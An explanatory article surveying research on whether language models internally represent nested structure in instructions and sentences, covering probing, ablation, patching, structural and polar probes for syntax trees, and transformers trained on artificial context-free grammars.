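# Do language models represent the hierarchical structure of plans and instructions?

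## What counts as representing nested structure

Hierarchical structure, or nesting, is the arrangement of parts inside larger parts, such as a clause in a sentence, a bracketed sum in a formula, a loop in a program, or an exception in an instruction. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive all of these as one line of text and write their answers one piece at a time. Even so, they often write code that runs and follow the exceptions in their instructions. They may do this by representing the nesting internally, or they may rely on shortcuts that work for most inputs but fail on unusual ones. The difference matters to anyone who relies on a model to follow complicated constraints or wants to inspect an action that a model has planned but not yet taken.

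### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then updates these lists through a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

Each layer has two main components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. At every token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, and uses them to combine information from those positions. A layer runs several of these operations, called attention heads, in parallel. The MLP works on one position at a time. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the heads as routing information between positions and the MLP layers as processing and enriching what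 the heads deliver.

Both components add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attention(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ is the stream once attention has added its share. Two consequences bear on nesting. Since outputs accumulate, information from an early layer can persist into later ones whether or not anything reads it again. And a head at layer 3 can draw only on what other positions hold at that stage, so a result that the model works out at layer 20 comes too late for it. A computation with many steps inside steps uses up layers.

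### Trees, depth and scope

A tree is a structure whose parts, called nodes, may contain further parts. Every node has one parent except the root, which stands for the whole and has none. A node's depth is the number of links between it and the root, and the tree distance between two nodes is the number of links on the shortest path between them. The scope of a condition, operator or name is the part of an instruction, formula or program that it applies to.

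An office assistant might be told, "Summarise the report. If it names a client, remove the name and, unless the client is public, ask for approval. Stay under 200 words." This instruction forms a tree with three branches at the root, which are the action "summarise the report", the condition "if it names a client", and the length limit. The condition has two branches, the action "remove the name" and a further condition, "unless the client is public". That inner condition has one branch, the action "ask for approval". So "summarise the report" is at depth 1, "remove the name" at depth 2 and "ask for approval" at depth 3. The request for approval and the length limit are next to each other in the text but four links apart in the tree.

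A flat list of the clauses keeps their content but loses the scope of each condition. The same clauses fit at least two other trees. In one, "unless the client is public" attaches higher in the tree and covers both actions. In the other, the request for approval no longer depends on "if it names a client".

| The report names | As written | "Unless" covers both actions | Approval outside the "if" |
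|---|---|---|---|
| no client | summarise only | summarise only | ask for approval |
| a private client | remove name, ask for approval | remove name, ask for approval | remove name, ask for approval |
| a public client | remove name | leave the name in | remove name |

All three trees give the same result for private clients, which are probably the most common case, so a model could represent the wrong tree, or none, and still pass most tests. Experiments can avoid this problem by keeping the clauses the same and changing only the scope, as one experiment on multi-part instructions does.

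### Rivals to an internal tree

A model could handle every row of the table correctly without representing the tree. It could represent only the flat list and fill in the connections from general knowledge, since offices are more likely to want approval for private clients than for public ones.

A nesting counter stores only the current depth. At "ask for approval", it would show that two conditions are in force but not which two. A stack stores the open items themselves, with the latest on top. Here it would hold the client condition, with the exception for public clients above it. Researchers study the difference between counters and stacks using strings of balanced brackets, called Dyck languages. In the string ([{}]), the depth, which is the size of the stack, is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 after each successive symbol. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021)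 describes the procedure, which pushes each opening bracket onto the stack and, at each closing bracket, removes the top one and checks that the types match.

A counter is enough for one type of bracket but not for two or more. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that with two or more types, the number of memory states the task requires grows exponentially with the length of the string, while the number of states a counter can have grows only polynomially. In a minimal example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), "([" and "[(" have the same depth but different stacks.

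A stack still holds less information than a tree, because it drops each item once that item closes. By the time a model reaches "Stay under 200 words", the stack for the office instruction is empty. To apply the exception after that point, the model needs a record of the closed branches or a way to recover them.

Visible marks offer another shortcut. Brackets, indentation, commas and words such as "if" tend to appear next to what they govern, so a rule like "a condition applies to the next action" often works. In the office instruction, this rule handles "unless" correctly but gets "if" wrong, because it applies the client condition only to removing the name. This error produces the last column of the table.

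The alternative that best suits transformers is to store no structure and retrieve it from the prompt when needed. Attention can reach the whole prompt, so a head can look up "unless the client is public" when the model is about to write a request for approval. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found this kind of retrieval in small transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, that they had trained on bracket strings. Depth, tree distance and the top of the stack were all decodable from the models, but performance depended on one attention link, from the closing position back to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random link cut it by 1.4. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, report a related pattern in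 full-size models that complete rhyming couplets. Information about the coming rhyme was decodable at the line break in the largest model of each of three families, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. The others continued to rely on the word they had to rhyme with.

Fetching on demand also requires some structure, since the attention head must pick the right bracket out of many. Sharma and colleagues took the directions their probes had found and removed them from the vectors that set the attention weights. Attention to the matching bracket then fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Looking back and representing structure can therefore be parts of the same mechanism. The difference still matters for auditing, because an auditor cannot read a structure in advance if the model assembles it only when it needs it.

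### What a probe can and cannot show

To test whether a model's activations encode a property, such as the depth of a clause, researchers train a probe. They run the model on many inputs without changing its weights, record the activation at a chosen layer and token, and label each activation with the property. A linear probe learns a weight matrix W and an offset b such that Wh + b predicts the label from the activation h. Researchers then score the probe on examples not used in training. More elaborate probes include the structural probe for grammatical trees.

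If the probe does well, the property is decodable, but the model may not use it. Barez and colleagues give several reasons for this. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property. The information may remain in the residual stream without any later layer using it. Or the probe may be flexible enough to compute the property itself.

Control tasks guard against that last possibility. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates current transformers. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 tags and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels, which it could do only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random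 one. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have achieved nearly all of its score by memorising. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that giving each word a fixed random label makes the task trivial and unlike language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb.

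A control task tests the probe, while a surface baseline tests how well a predictor does with only visible features of the input, such as position, length or the number of brackets so far. This is a demanding test for claims about nesting because, as Jiang points out, bracket depth equals opening brackets minus closing ones, so a probe can recover depth from any activation that keeps those two counts, without further computation by the model.

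An untrained network is another useful baseline. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to report the digit at position D when a number N is written in base B. The formula, ⌊N/B^D⌋ mod B, is nested, since computing it means raising B to the power D, dividing N by the result, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by B. Linear probes recovered the inner steps with an R² of 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect prediction, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for a regression on N, B and D alone. But probes of the same networks before training recovered much of the same information, in some cases nearly as well, so the high scores alone are not strong evidence that the trained networks do the arithmetic in stages.

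A perfect probe score can be badly misleading, as Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one for deductive reasoning, one for inductive and one for abductive (choosing the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. A second probe necessarily identified the source benchmark equally well, because each type came from a single benchmark. The researchers then subtracted from the activations everything that a linear regression could predict from the source, the number of answer options and the length of the response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%.

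The title overstates what this experiment establishes. Each reasoning type in the data comes from its own source, so subtracting the source signal also subtracts the reasoning signal, and accuracy was almost certain to fall to chance. Sahoo and colleagues concede that the procedure may remove real signal. The experiment does establish that the original 100% accuracy could reflect the style of each source's exam questions rather than the type of reasoning. Any study of nesting has the same problem if its deeper examples are also longer or come from a different template.

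### Intervening on activations

Ablation tests how removing something from a model's activations affects its performance. To remove a direction w of length 1, researchers replace the activation h with h − (h·w)w and run the rest of the model as usual. Jiang found that the size of the performance drop does not reliably show whether the model needed the removed information, although researchers customarily infer that it did from a large drop and that it did not from a negligible one. After deleting a probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained, and it recovered the original accuracy (1.000 for bracket depth in a small transformer) because other directions still carried the information.

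Jiang's remedy is to keep deleting directions and refitting the probe until no linear probe beats chance or the budget runs out, and then to compare the damage with that from deleting a random set of the same size. This can reverse the conclusion drawn from deleting a single direction. On two tasks that require tracking a running state, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd, deleting one direction lowered small models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger set removed between 78% and 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of model and task, while random deletions removed at most 3.9%.

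Sharma and colleagues deleted the depth directions and a few distance directions from the residual stream of their bracket models, and this did almost no harm. That null result can't show that the models didn't need depth or distance. Their result for the attention link doesn't have this limitation, because it depends on blocking a route rather than erasing a quantity.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the matching activation from another. Suppose a report names a public client, and two prompts differ only in whether "unless" covers one action or both. Researchers could copy an activation from the run where it covers both into the run where it covers one. If that activation carries the scope and the model uses it, the summary should now keep the client's name and otherwise stay the same. Because patching swaps specific content, it can show what kind of information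 a route through the model carries.

Darade and Thorat used it this way on their digit task. The inner steps of the formula had been most decodable at the token for the digit position, so they replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what they would have read in another problem. No answer changed when the other problem differed only in N or only in B, but 99.84% of answers switched to those of the other problem when it differed only in D. The division N/B^D was therefore present in the activation, but the answer positions used only D from that token. How the networks combine the three inputs at the answer positions remains open, and that last stage could still be step-by-step arithmetic.

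Steering adds a vector v to the activations h during a run, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on examples with some property minus the average on examples without it. If the property then shows up in the output, the direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues caution that steering can disturb several features at once and work through unintended pathways, so its effect should be compared with that of random vectors of equal size. In Sahoo and colleagues' experiment, steering from one reasoning type towards another did no better than random directions (p = 0.286), though on no more than 15 questions.

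### Three tests

A probe has to decode the structure better than a predictor that sees only surface features such as position, length and bracket counts, and it must have little capacity to memorise. The best evidence comes from inputs that have the same words and format but different trees. Even then, decoding depth alone is weak evidence, because depth can be tracked with a simple counter. It is stronger evidence if the probe can recover which condition governs which action and how far apart two parts are in the tree.

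A probe that detects nested structure should generalise to deeper or new trees, while one that relies on patterns specific to shallow examples should fail on deep ones. Sharma and colleagues trained probes on bracket strings nested at most four deep and tested them on strings that reached a depth of eight or more. For the depth probe, the correlation between predicted and true depth fell from 0.67 on familiar strings to 0.38 on the deeper ones, where its predictions were worse than always guessing the average. A probe for the top of the stack stayed at 100%. The models' own accuracy on distant brackets remained at least 99.4%, so a probe's failure does not by itself show that the model has failed.

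To show that a model causally uses a representation of the tree, an intervention on that representation must change the output in the way the tree predicts. Worse performance alone is weak evidence, because almost any large enough intervention causes it. For example, changing the scope of "unless" should change what the model does with a public client's name without affecting the 200-word limit. Whether a model uses a representation also depends on the task. Jiang's bracket models had to report depth, and erasing 32 directions that carried it removed 83% of the transformer's accuracy above chance, compared with 4% for random directions. The models of Sharma and colleagues had to name the right closing bracket, which requires more information than depth.

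## Sentence syntax: grammatical trees in hidden states

Grammar is a convenient place to look for nesting because linguists have annotated the trees of many thousands of real sentences by hand. Researchers can compare these trees with the ones they recover from a model's activations.

### Dependency and constituent trees

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence, except the root, to the word it depends on, called its head. In "Keys to cabinets rattle", the root is the verb "rattle". Under Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme, "keys" depends on "rattle" as its subject, "cabinets" depends on "keys", and "to" depends on "cabinets". "Cabinets" is next to "rattle" in the text but two links away in the tree, while "keys" is three words away but only one link away. The verb agrees with "keys" rather than "cabinets", so making "keys" singular changes the verb: "A key to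 cabinets rattles".

A constituent tree groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. "Keys to cabinets rattle" is grouped as [[keys [to cabinets]] rattle], so "to cabinets" and "keys to cabinets" are constituents, but "cabinets rattle" is not.

### The structural probe

The standard method for finding dependency trees in activations comes from Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*. They looked for a matrix B that transforms activations so that the squared distance between two words matches their tree distance:

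‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² ≈ d_tree(i, j)

Here h_i and h_j are the activations for words i and j. Training adjusts B to reduce the absolute error over all pairs of words in the training sentences. Dividing each sentence's error by the square of its length keeps long sentences, which have more pairs, from dominating. A second matrix B is trained separately to make the squared length ‖Bh_i‖² match the depth of word i.

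Suppose each of a model's activations had only four numbers, and B kept the first three and dropped the fourth, which might encode something unrelated to grammar.

| Word | Activation h | Bh | Squared length of Bh | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rattle | (0, 0, 0, 7) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| keys | (1, 0, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| cabinets | (1, 1, 0, 3) | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| to | (1, 1, 1, 9) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |

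In the raw activations, the squared distance from "rattle" is 1 + 25 = 26 for "keys" and 1 + 1 + 16 = 18 for "cabinets", so the wrong noun is closer. After applying B, the squared distances are 1 and 2, which match the tree. Squaring works here because each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to the others, so by Pythagoras' theorem each link adds 1 to the squared distance. In this toy case, the same matrix happens to work for both distance and depth.

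Researchers turn distances into a minimum spanning tree by linking the closest pair of words, then the next closest, and so on, skipping any link that would close a loop. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) shows that exact distances determine the whole tree except the direction of its links. Depth gives the direction, since the deeper of two linked words is the dependent. Later researchers adapted the approach to program code (AST-Probe) and to trees in reasoning tasks (H-probes).

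Hewitt and Manning tested the probe on ELMo and BERT, using newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated English. BERT is a transformer that predicts missing words from the text on both sides.

| Input to the probe | Links recovered | Correlation with tree distance | Root identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model: each word joined to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 | 2.9% |
| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8% | 0.44 | 54.3% |
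| The same vectors, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 | 54.3% |
| The same vectors, after an untrained network layer | 59.8% | 0.73 | 64.4% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 | 89.4% |

Joining neighbouring words recovers almost half of the links, so a score of 82.5% is less impressive than it looks. The fairest comparison is with the untrained layer, which combines information from surrounding words but has learned nothing about language. BERT scores 22.7 points higher. The probe's accuracy stopped improving once B mapped activations to 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 1,024 in BERT-large.

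### Adding the type and direction of each link

"The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" have the same distances between the verb and its two nouns, so the structural probe cannot be used to determine who is chasing whom. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, proposed that the direction of the vector between two linked words encodes the type of link. Their polar probe learns one matrix for both distance and direction. In the toy example, the step from "rattle" to "keys" is (1, 0, 0), which would stand for "subject of", and the step from "keys" to "cabinets" is (0, 1, 0), for "modifier of". Reversing either step flips its sign, so the sign shows which word is the head.

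Training adds an angular error to the structural probe's distance error. For two links with transformed vectors Bs and Bs′, the angular error is

(cos(Bs, Bs′) − m)²

where m is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 otherwise. This pushes links of one type into line and links of different types to right angles. To classify a new link, the probe compares it with the average vector for each type.

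The two aims conflict when a construction nests inside itself. In "keys to cabinets in offices", "cabinets" modifies "keys" and "offices" modifies "cabinets". If both links are unit steps in the same direction, the squared distance from "keys" to "offices" is 4, although the words are only two links apart in the tree. The minimum spanning tree can still be correct, because linked words remain closest.

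Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the polar probe on web text using BERT-large and two decoder-only models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Decoder-only models, the kind behind current assistants, cannot attend to later words. The researchers scored how well direction separates links of the same type from links of different types, where chance is 50%. The polar probe scored 95%, the structural probe 74%, raw activations 80%, and a polar probe on an untrained model 50%. The researchers suggest that raw activations do well because words of the same class, such as nouns, cluster together. Some of the information about link types may therefore be information about word classes.

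On the stricter measure, which requires a link, its type and its direction all to be correct, the polar probe scored 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama-2-7B and 60.6% for Mistral-7B, all at layer 16. The probe was also tested on 100 nested sentences such as "The book that the boy besides the car reads fascinates my teacher". In a plot of the transformed activations, the words of the main clause were arranged nearly the same way with or without the nested clause. This is encouraging, but the plot shows average positions, which can hide many errors in individual sentences.

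### Where the probes fail

Most links in ordinary text are short, so average scores are a poor measure of how well a probe handles long or deeply nested ones. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) re-examined both probes on layer 16 of the same three models. It used web text and 80,000 generated sentences with one to three levels of nesting, mostly built on three patterns.

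| Pattern | Example with two levels | Effect of adding a level |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | The subject moves further from its verb, with more nouns between |
| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Outer subjects move further from their verbs, while the innermost pair stays adjacent |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | Depth grows, while each subject stays close to its verb |

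They also lengthened simple sentences with adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves". This separates the subject from the verb without adding another noun that could be mistaken for the subject. A distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with distance than the structural probe's.

Depth also caused errors. At a depth of ten in web text, the probes did about as well as raw activations with no trained matrix. In centre-embedded sentences, accuracy on the innermost subject and verb fell as nesting increased, even though the two words were always adjacent, and raw activations again matched both probes. Within a single centre-embedded sentence, however, distance mattered more than depth, and the inner pairs scored higher than the outer ones because their words were closer together.

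When a sentence contained even one prepositional phrase, the polar probe produced more wrong trees than correct ones, tending to link the verb to both nouns. It did worst when the nouns were both singular or both plural, as in "Keys to cabinets rattle". If the verb links to both nouns, the nouns cannot link to each other, so "cabinets" no longer modifies "keys". The same error in an instruction would attach a condition to the wrong action. The problem was somewhat smaller for BERT-large, perhaps because it processes the words on both sides.

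It is unclear whether these errors come from the probe or the model. Earlier studies that Diego-Simón and colleagues cite found that a matching noun makes language models assign a higher probability to the correct verb form, the opposite of its effect on the probe. But when both nouns are plural, a model that picked the wrong one would still produce the right verb form. The researchers suggest several causes, including training data dominated by links between adjacent words, a representation that a linear probe distorts, and models that don't fully encode the structure. Their data cannot distinguish among these causes. Overall, both probes still recovered links far better than raw activations or a guess based on distance.

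The structural probe recovers some kinds of grammatical link much less accurately than others. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) scored the probe separately on 42 types of link in five models, including the decoder-only GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B. Fixed grammatical patterns, such as the link between a passive verb and its auxiliary, scored highest. Links between whole clauses scored lowest, and rarity does not explain this, since some equally rare types scored far higher. Among the lowest were adverbial clauses, as in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Clauses that begin with "if" or "unless" attach in the same way, so the links that attach conditions to instructions are among those the probe recovers least accurately.

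For BERT-base, the average distance between the linked words, the spread of those distances and the variety of head words together explained 74% of the differences in how easily different types of link could be recovered. Links were harder to recover when their heads varied more in meaning. The other four models showed the same pattern. A fully abstract representation of "subject of" would be equally easy to read whatever the verb, so Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect of head variety as a measure of how far the models fall short of abstraction.

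### Nonsense words

A probe could also appear to find grammar by relying on the meanings of words. In "The chef chopped the onions", for example, a reader could guess who did the chopping without knowing the word order. To test for this, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words in ordinary sentences with invented ones that kept the same grammatical endings, as in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". This left the trees unchanged, so probes that relied only on grammar should have scored the same.

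The scores fell for all three models, BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. A variant of the structural probe trained directly to recover the correct tree lost an average of 15.4 percentage points but still beat every baseline, by 20.4 points for BERT. The researchers compared the original structural probe's correlation with tree distance to that of a baseline that ignores the words and guesses the most common tree for each sentence length. BERT's lead over that baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2, the only decoder-only model, scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from joining neighbouring words.

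Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the models lack syntax. They had trained the probes on ordinary text, where meaning and grammar go together, so the probes may have learned to use both even if the activations also encode grammar separately. A fairer test would also train the probes on nonsense, but there were too few invented words for that. They also point out that an undirected, unlabelled tree carries little information. A five-word sentence has only 125 such trees, compared with more than a billion once each link has a direction and one of 36 types. The polar probe partly answers this complaint because it has to recover both the direction and the type of each link.

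Two later results suggest that the probes do not depend on meaning alone. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that unpredictable words had little effect on accuracy. This is a milder test than nonsense, because an unexpected noun is still recognisably a noun. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that removed directions from the activations. Removing the average direction for a sentence's meaning left pairs of sentences with the same grammar about as similar as removing an unrelated meaning direction did. In the reverse test, removing the direction for a sentence's grammar reduced the similarity between paraphrases more than removing an unrelated grammar direction did. Grammar therefore seems to survive without the meaning direction, but the representation of meaning overlaps with that of grammar.

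### Changing the tree inside the model

None of this shows that a model uses the trees. Vigneaux and colleagues say that nobody has yet proved this for the encoding that structural probes detect. Early interventions on natural language changed single features. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a study in which researchers trained a probe to read whether a subject was singular or plural from the activations of an older type of network. Using the probe to adjust those activations made the network better at choosing verb forms. This is good evidence that the network used one grammatical feature, but not that it used a tree.

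Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, altered the syntactic tree in BERT's hidden states. They gave BERT sentences with a gap, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word should be "were" if "the boy and the dog" is one phrase, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. They adjusted BERT's activations at a given layer in small steps until a structural probe decoded one of the two trees from them. They then ran the remaining layers on the altered activations and checked whether the prediction had moved towards the matching verb. The input text stays the same, so any such shift must come from the change to the activations.

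They found evidence that BERT uses something like tree distance to fill the gap. Probes recovered trees very well from a version of BERT further trained to answer questions, but its answers did not appear to depend on them. Closely related models can therefore encode the same structure and differ in whether they use it for their task. A weakness of the method is that the adjustment made to satisfy the probe may alter more than grammar. Using two valid readings of the same sentence reduces that risk but does not remove it.

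Most models in structural probe studies, like BERT, process the whole sentence at once, as *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) points out. A decoder-only model has to work from an unfinished sentence. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues, 2022) introduced probes for this case, which read the state of a stack-based parser partway through the sentence rather than a complete tree. The probes predicted which reading a model preferred when the opening of a sentence was ambiguous, and using them to alter activations steered the model's behaviour. This is the most direct evidence in this section that decoder-only models use sentence structure to predict the next word.

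*On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) examines which components a model uses to transform the grammar of a sentence. Switching off attention heads and MLPs one at a time showed that MLPs accounted for 65% of the total effect and attention for 35%. The experiment used only single transformations, so it did not test cases where one transformation is applied inside another.

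### Deleting words

A model's behaviour can also reveal structure without access to its activations. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024) told people and ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version) that a man called John would say "she had" for "She had an idea", then asked what he would say for "We put some orders together". Answering "We put together" deletes "some orders", which is a constituent, while answering "We put some" deletes "orders together", which is not. The prompt doesn't mention grammar, and the single example fits many possible rules.

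Both people and ChatGPT deleted whole constituents far more often than chance. On matched English and Chinese sentences, people did so 93% of the time in English and 97% in Chinese, while ChatGPT did so 87% and 43% of the time. ChatGPT was therefore much less humanlike in Chinese, though still above chance. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results to ChatGPT. For comparison, a small network given only the properties and positions of individual words needed about 50 training examples to reach the same rate in the first experiment. In the published version of the study, *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation* (2025), a GPT-2 with no prior training on language needed a hundred or more.

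Their choice of constituent is more informative. In some tests, the example removed a noun phrase directly below the verb phrase, but the new sentence had its noun phrase one level further down, inside "for the future". Deleting "the future" matches the type of phrase, while deleting "for the future" matches its place in the tree. People and ChatGPT mostly matched the place in English but leaned towards the type in Chinese. Both groups were also more likely to keep the preposition and delete only the noun phrase when the verb and preposition commonly go together, as in "look at".

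Liu and colleagues then paired each test sentence with many different examples and looked for the tree that best explained the deletions. Suppose in 1,000 tests on "John found the cat", participants delete "the cat" 530 times, "found the cat" 440 times and "John found" 30 times. The tree [John [found [the cat]]] contains the first two strings and explains 97% of the deletions, while [[John found] [the cat]] explains only 56%. With real data, the best trees explained about 80% of deletions for both people and ChatGPT, and they resembled the linguists' trees more than chance would predict.

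Across sentences, the accuracy of the trees ChatGPT produced when asked to parse was not strongly correlated with the accuracy of the trees inferred from its deletions. An auditor who asks a model to describe the structure of an instruction may therefore learn little about the structure that governs its response.

The main objection is that identifying a constituent is easier than building a tree. A reader commenting on *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, argues that the words in a constituent also tend to form a unit of meaning and to occur together often, so a model could find constituents without representing several levels at once. The linguist Mark Liberman makes a related point in *Latent trees*, on the same blog, using counts of adjacent word pairs in medical abstracts. "Sickle cell" occurs 10,561 times and "cell anemia" 2,422 times, which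 is enough to group "sickle cell anemia" correctly as [[sickle cell] anemia].

Counts of word pairs cannot fully explain these deletions, because ChatGPT still deleted constituents in meaningless sentences such as "The obvious summer lies on the retrieval", whose words rarely occur together. Patterns over classes of words, such as an article followed by a noun, could still be enough. Each reconstructed tree combines deletions from many separate prompts, so the trees do not show that ChatGPT represents nested constituents. It may have identified "the cat" in one prompt and "found the cat" in another without ever representing one inside the other.

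Some decoder-only models also miss structure that affects human readers. People find a long question easier when a clause boundary, rather than a noun phrase, comes between the question word and the verb it belongs with. Linguists take this as a sign that readers use the boundary as an intermediate step in linking the two. *Successive-cyclic movement in humans and neural language models* finds no such advantage in three GPT-style models and attributes this to their reliance on shallow patterns in text. It covers only English and leaves open whether larger models would do better.

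## Artificial grammars: how a transformer can build a tree

When a structural probe attaches a verb to the wrong noun, the error may come from the probe or from the model, and it is hard to tell which when using natural sentences. Some researchers get around this by inventing a grammar, generating millions of strings from it and training a transformer only on those strings. They then know the correct tree for every string, and the network can't use meaning to guess the tree because the symbols have none.

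### Context-free grammars

A context-free grammar is a set of rules for rewriting symbols. Each rule replaces a single symbol with a sequence of others, whatever stands on either side of it. Symbols that have such rules are nonterminals, and they correspond to phrases. Terminals have no rules and make up the visible string. This grammar has four rules, with S as its root:

- S → P Q
- P → x y
- P → x y x
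- Q → y x

We derive a string by starting with S and rewriting it as P Q. Rewriting P with its longer rule gives x y x Q, and rewriting Q gives x y x y x. The tree is [[x y x] [y x]], with P above the first three tokens and Q above the last two.

A parser cannot recover the tree from the string by taking the first rule that fits, because the right choice for the first phrase depends on later tokens. The string opens with x y, which could be a P. The next two tokens are also x y, so the parser would make a second P and be left with P P x, which no rule can produce.

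### Parsing by dynamic programming

Dynamic programming avoids these dead ends by solving each small problem once and storing the answer for use in larger ones. For every stretch of the string, from just after position i up to position j, the parser records whether a symbol A could have produced it. It writes DP(i, j, A) = 1 if so. For a rule A → B C, this holds whenever some split point k gives DP(i, k, B) = 1 and DP(k, j, C) = 1. On the example string, the parser finds these stretches, working from short to long:

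| Tokens | Text | Possible phrase | In the final tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | x y | P | no |
| 2–3 | y x | Q | no |
| 3–4 | x y | P | no |
| 4–5 | y x | Q | yes |
| 1–3 | x y x | P | yes |
| 3–5 | x y x | P | no |
| 1–5 | x y x y x | S | yes |

For the last row, the parser tries every split of the string. A split after token 2 gives a P followed by x y x, which is not a Q. A split after token 3 gives a P and a Q, so the string is a valid S. The parser checks every stretch at every split point, so the number of steps grows with the cube of the string's length.

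To write a string, a transformer must also calculate which symbols can come next. After x y, the next symbol can be y, if the P is complete and Q begins, or x, if the P still needs its final x. After x y x, the P is complete, so only y can follow.

### Training on a single grammar

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, built seven grammars, each with seven levels from the root to the terminals. Every rule produced two or three symbols, so a string could be up to 3⁶ = 729 tokens long. Five of the grammars had only three symbols at each level below the root, so they were locally ambiguous: the same few tokens could belong to many phrases. In the hardest grammar, each nonterminal had three or four rules and the median string had 247 tokens. English is much easier to parse piece by piece. In the Penn Treebank's grammar, for instance, an adverb followed by an adjective always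 forms an adjective phrase. A follow-up, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2025), added a grammar one level deeper, whose strings are twice as long and take eight times as much work to parse.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a separate 12-layer network, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on 4.9 billion tokens from each grammar. The networks were trained only to predict the next token, without being given any rules or trees. To test a network, the researchers had it complete a new string from the first 50 tokens, then used dynamic programming to check whether the whole string was valid. Networks that encoded the relative distance between tokens were close to perfect, even on the hardest grammar. The original GPT-2 design, which numbers positions from the start of the text, did noticeably worse on the two hardest grammars.

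Memorisation cannot explain these results. Among 20,000 generated strings, the sequences of phrases two levels above the tokens hardly ever repeated, which implies hundreds of millions of possible sequences, more than the network has parameters. Accuracy also stayed high when each terminal stood for a set of words. The task was harder with a 90-word vocabulary in which one word could stand for several terminals, but the network with relative positions still completed 92% to 98% of strings correctly, compared with 70% to 75% for the original design.

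### Ancestors and boundaries

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained linear probes to identify the phrase that contained each token at every level, known as the token's ancestors. The probe read the last layer's activations across the whole string. For the hardest grammar, it identified this percentage of ancestors correctly:

| Level of the phrase | Original GPT-2 | GPT-2 with relative positions | DeBERTa | Untrained network |
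|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, just above the tokens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| 5 | 97.6 | 97.5 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| 4 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| 3 | 88.4 | 92.9 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| 2, just below the root | 85.9 | 93.5 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

DeBERTa is a variant of BERT. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that it can usually fill in a missing token from about 20 surrounding ones, so its training does less to make it learn the upper levels of the tree.

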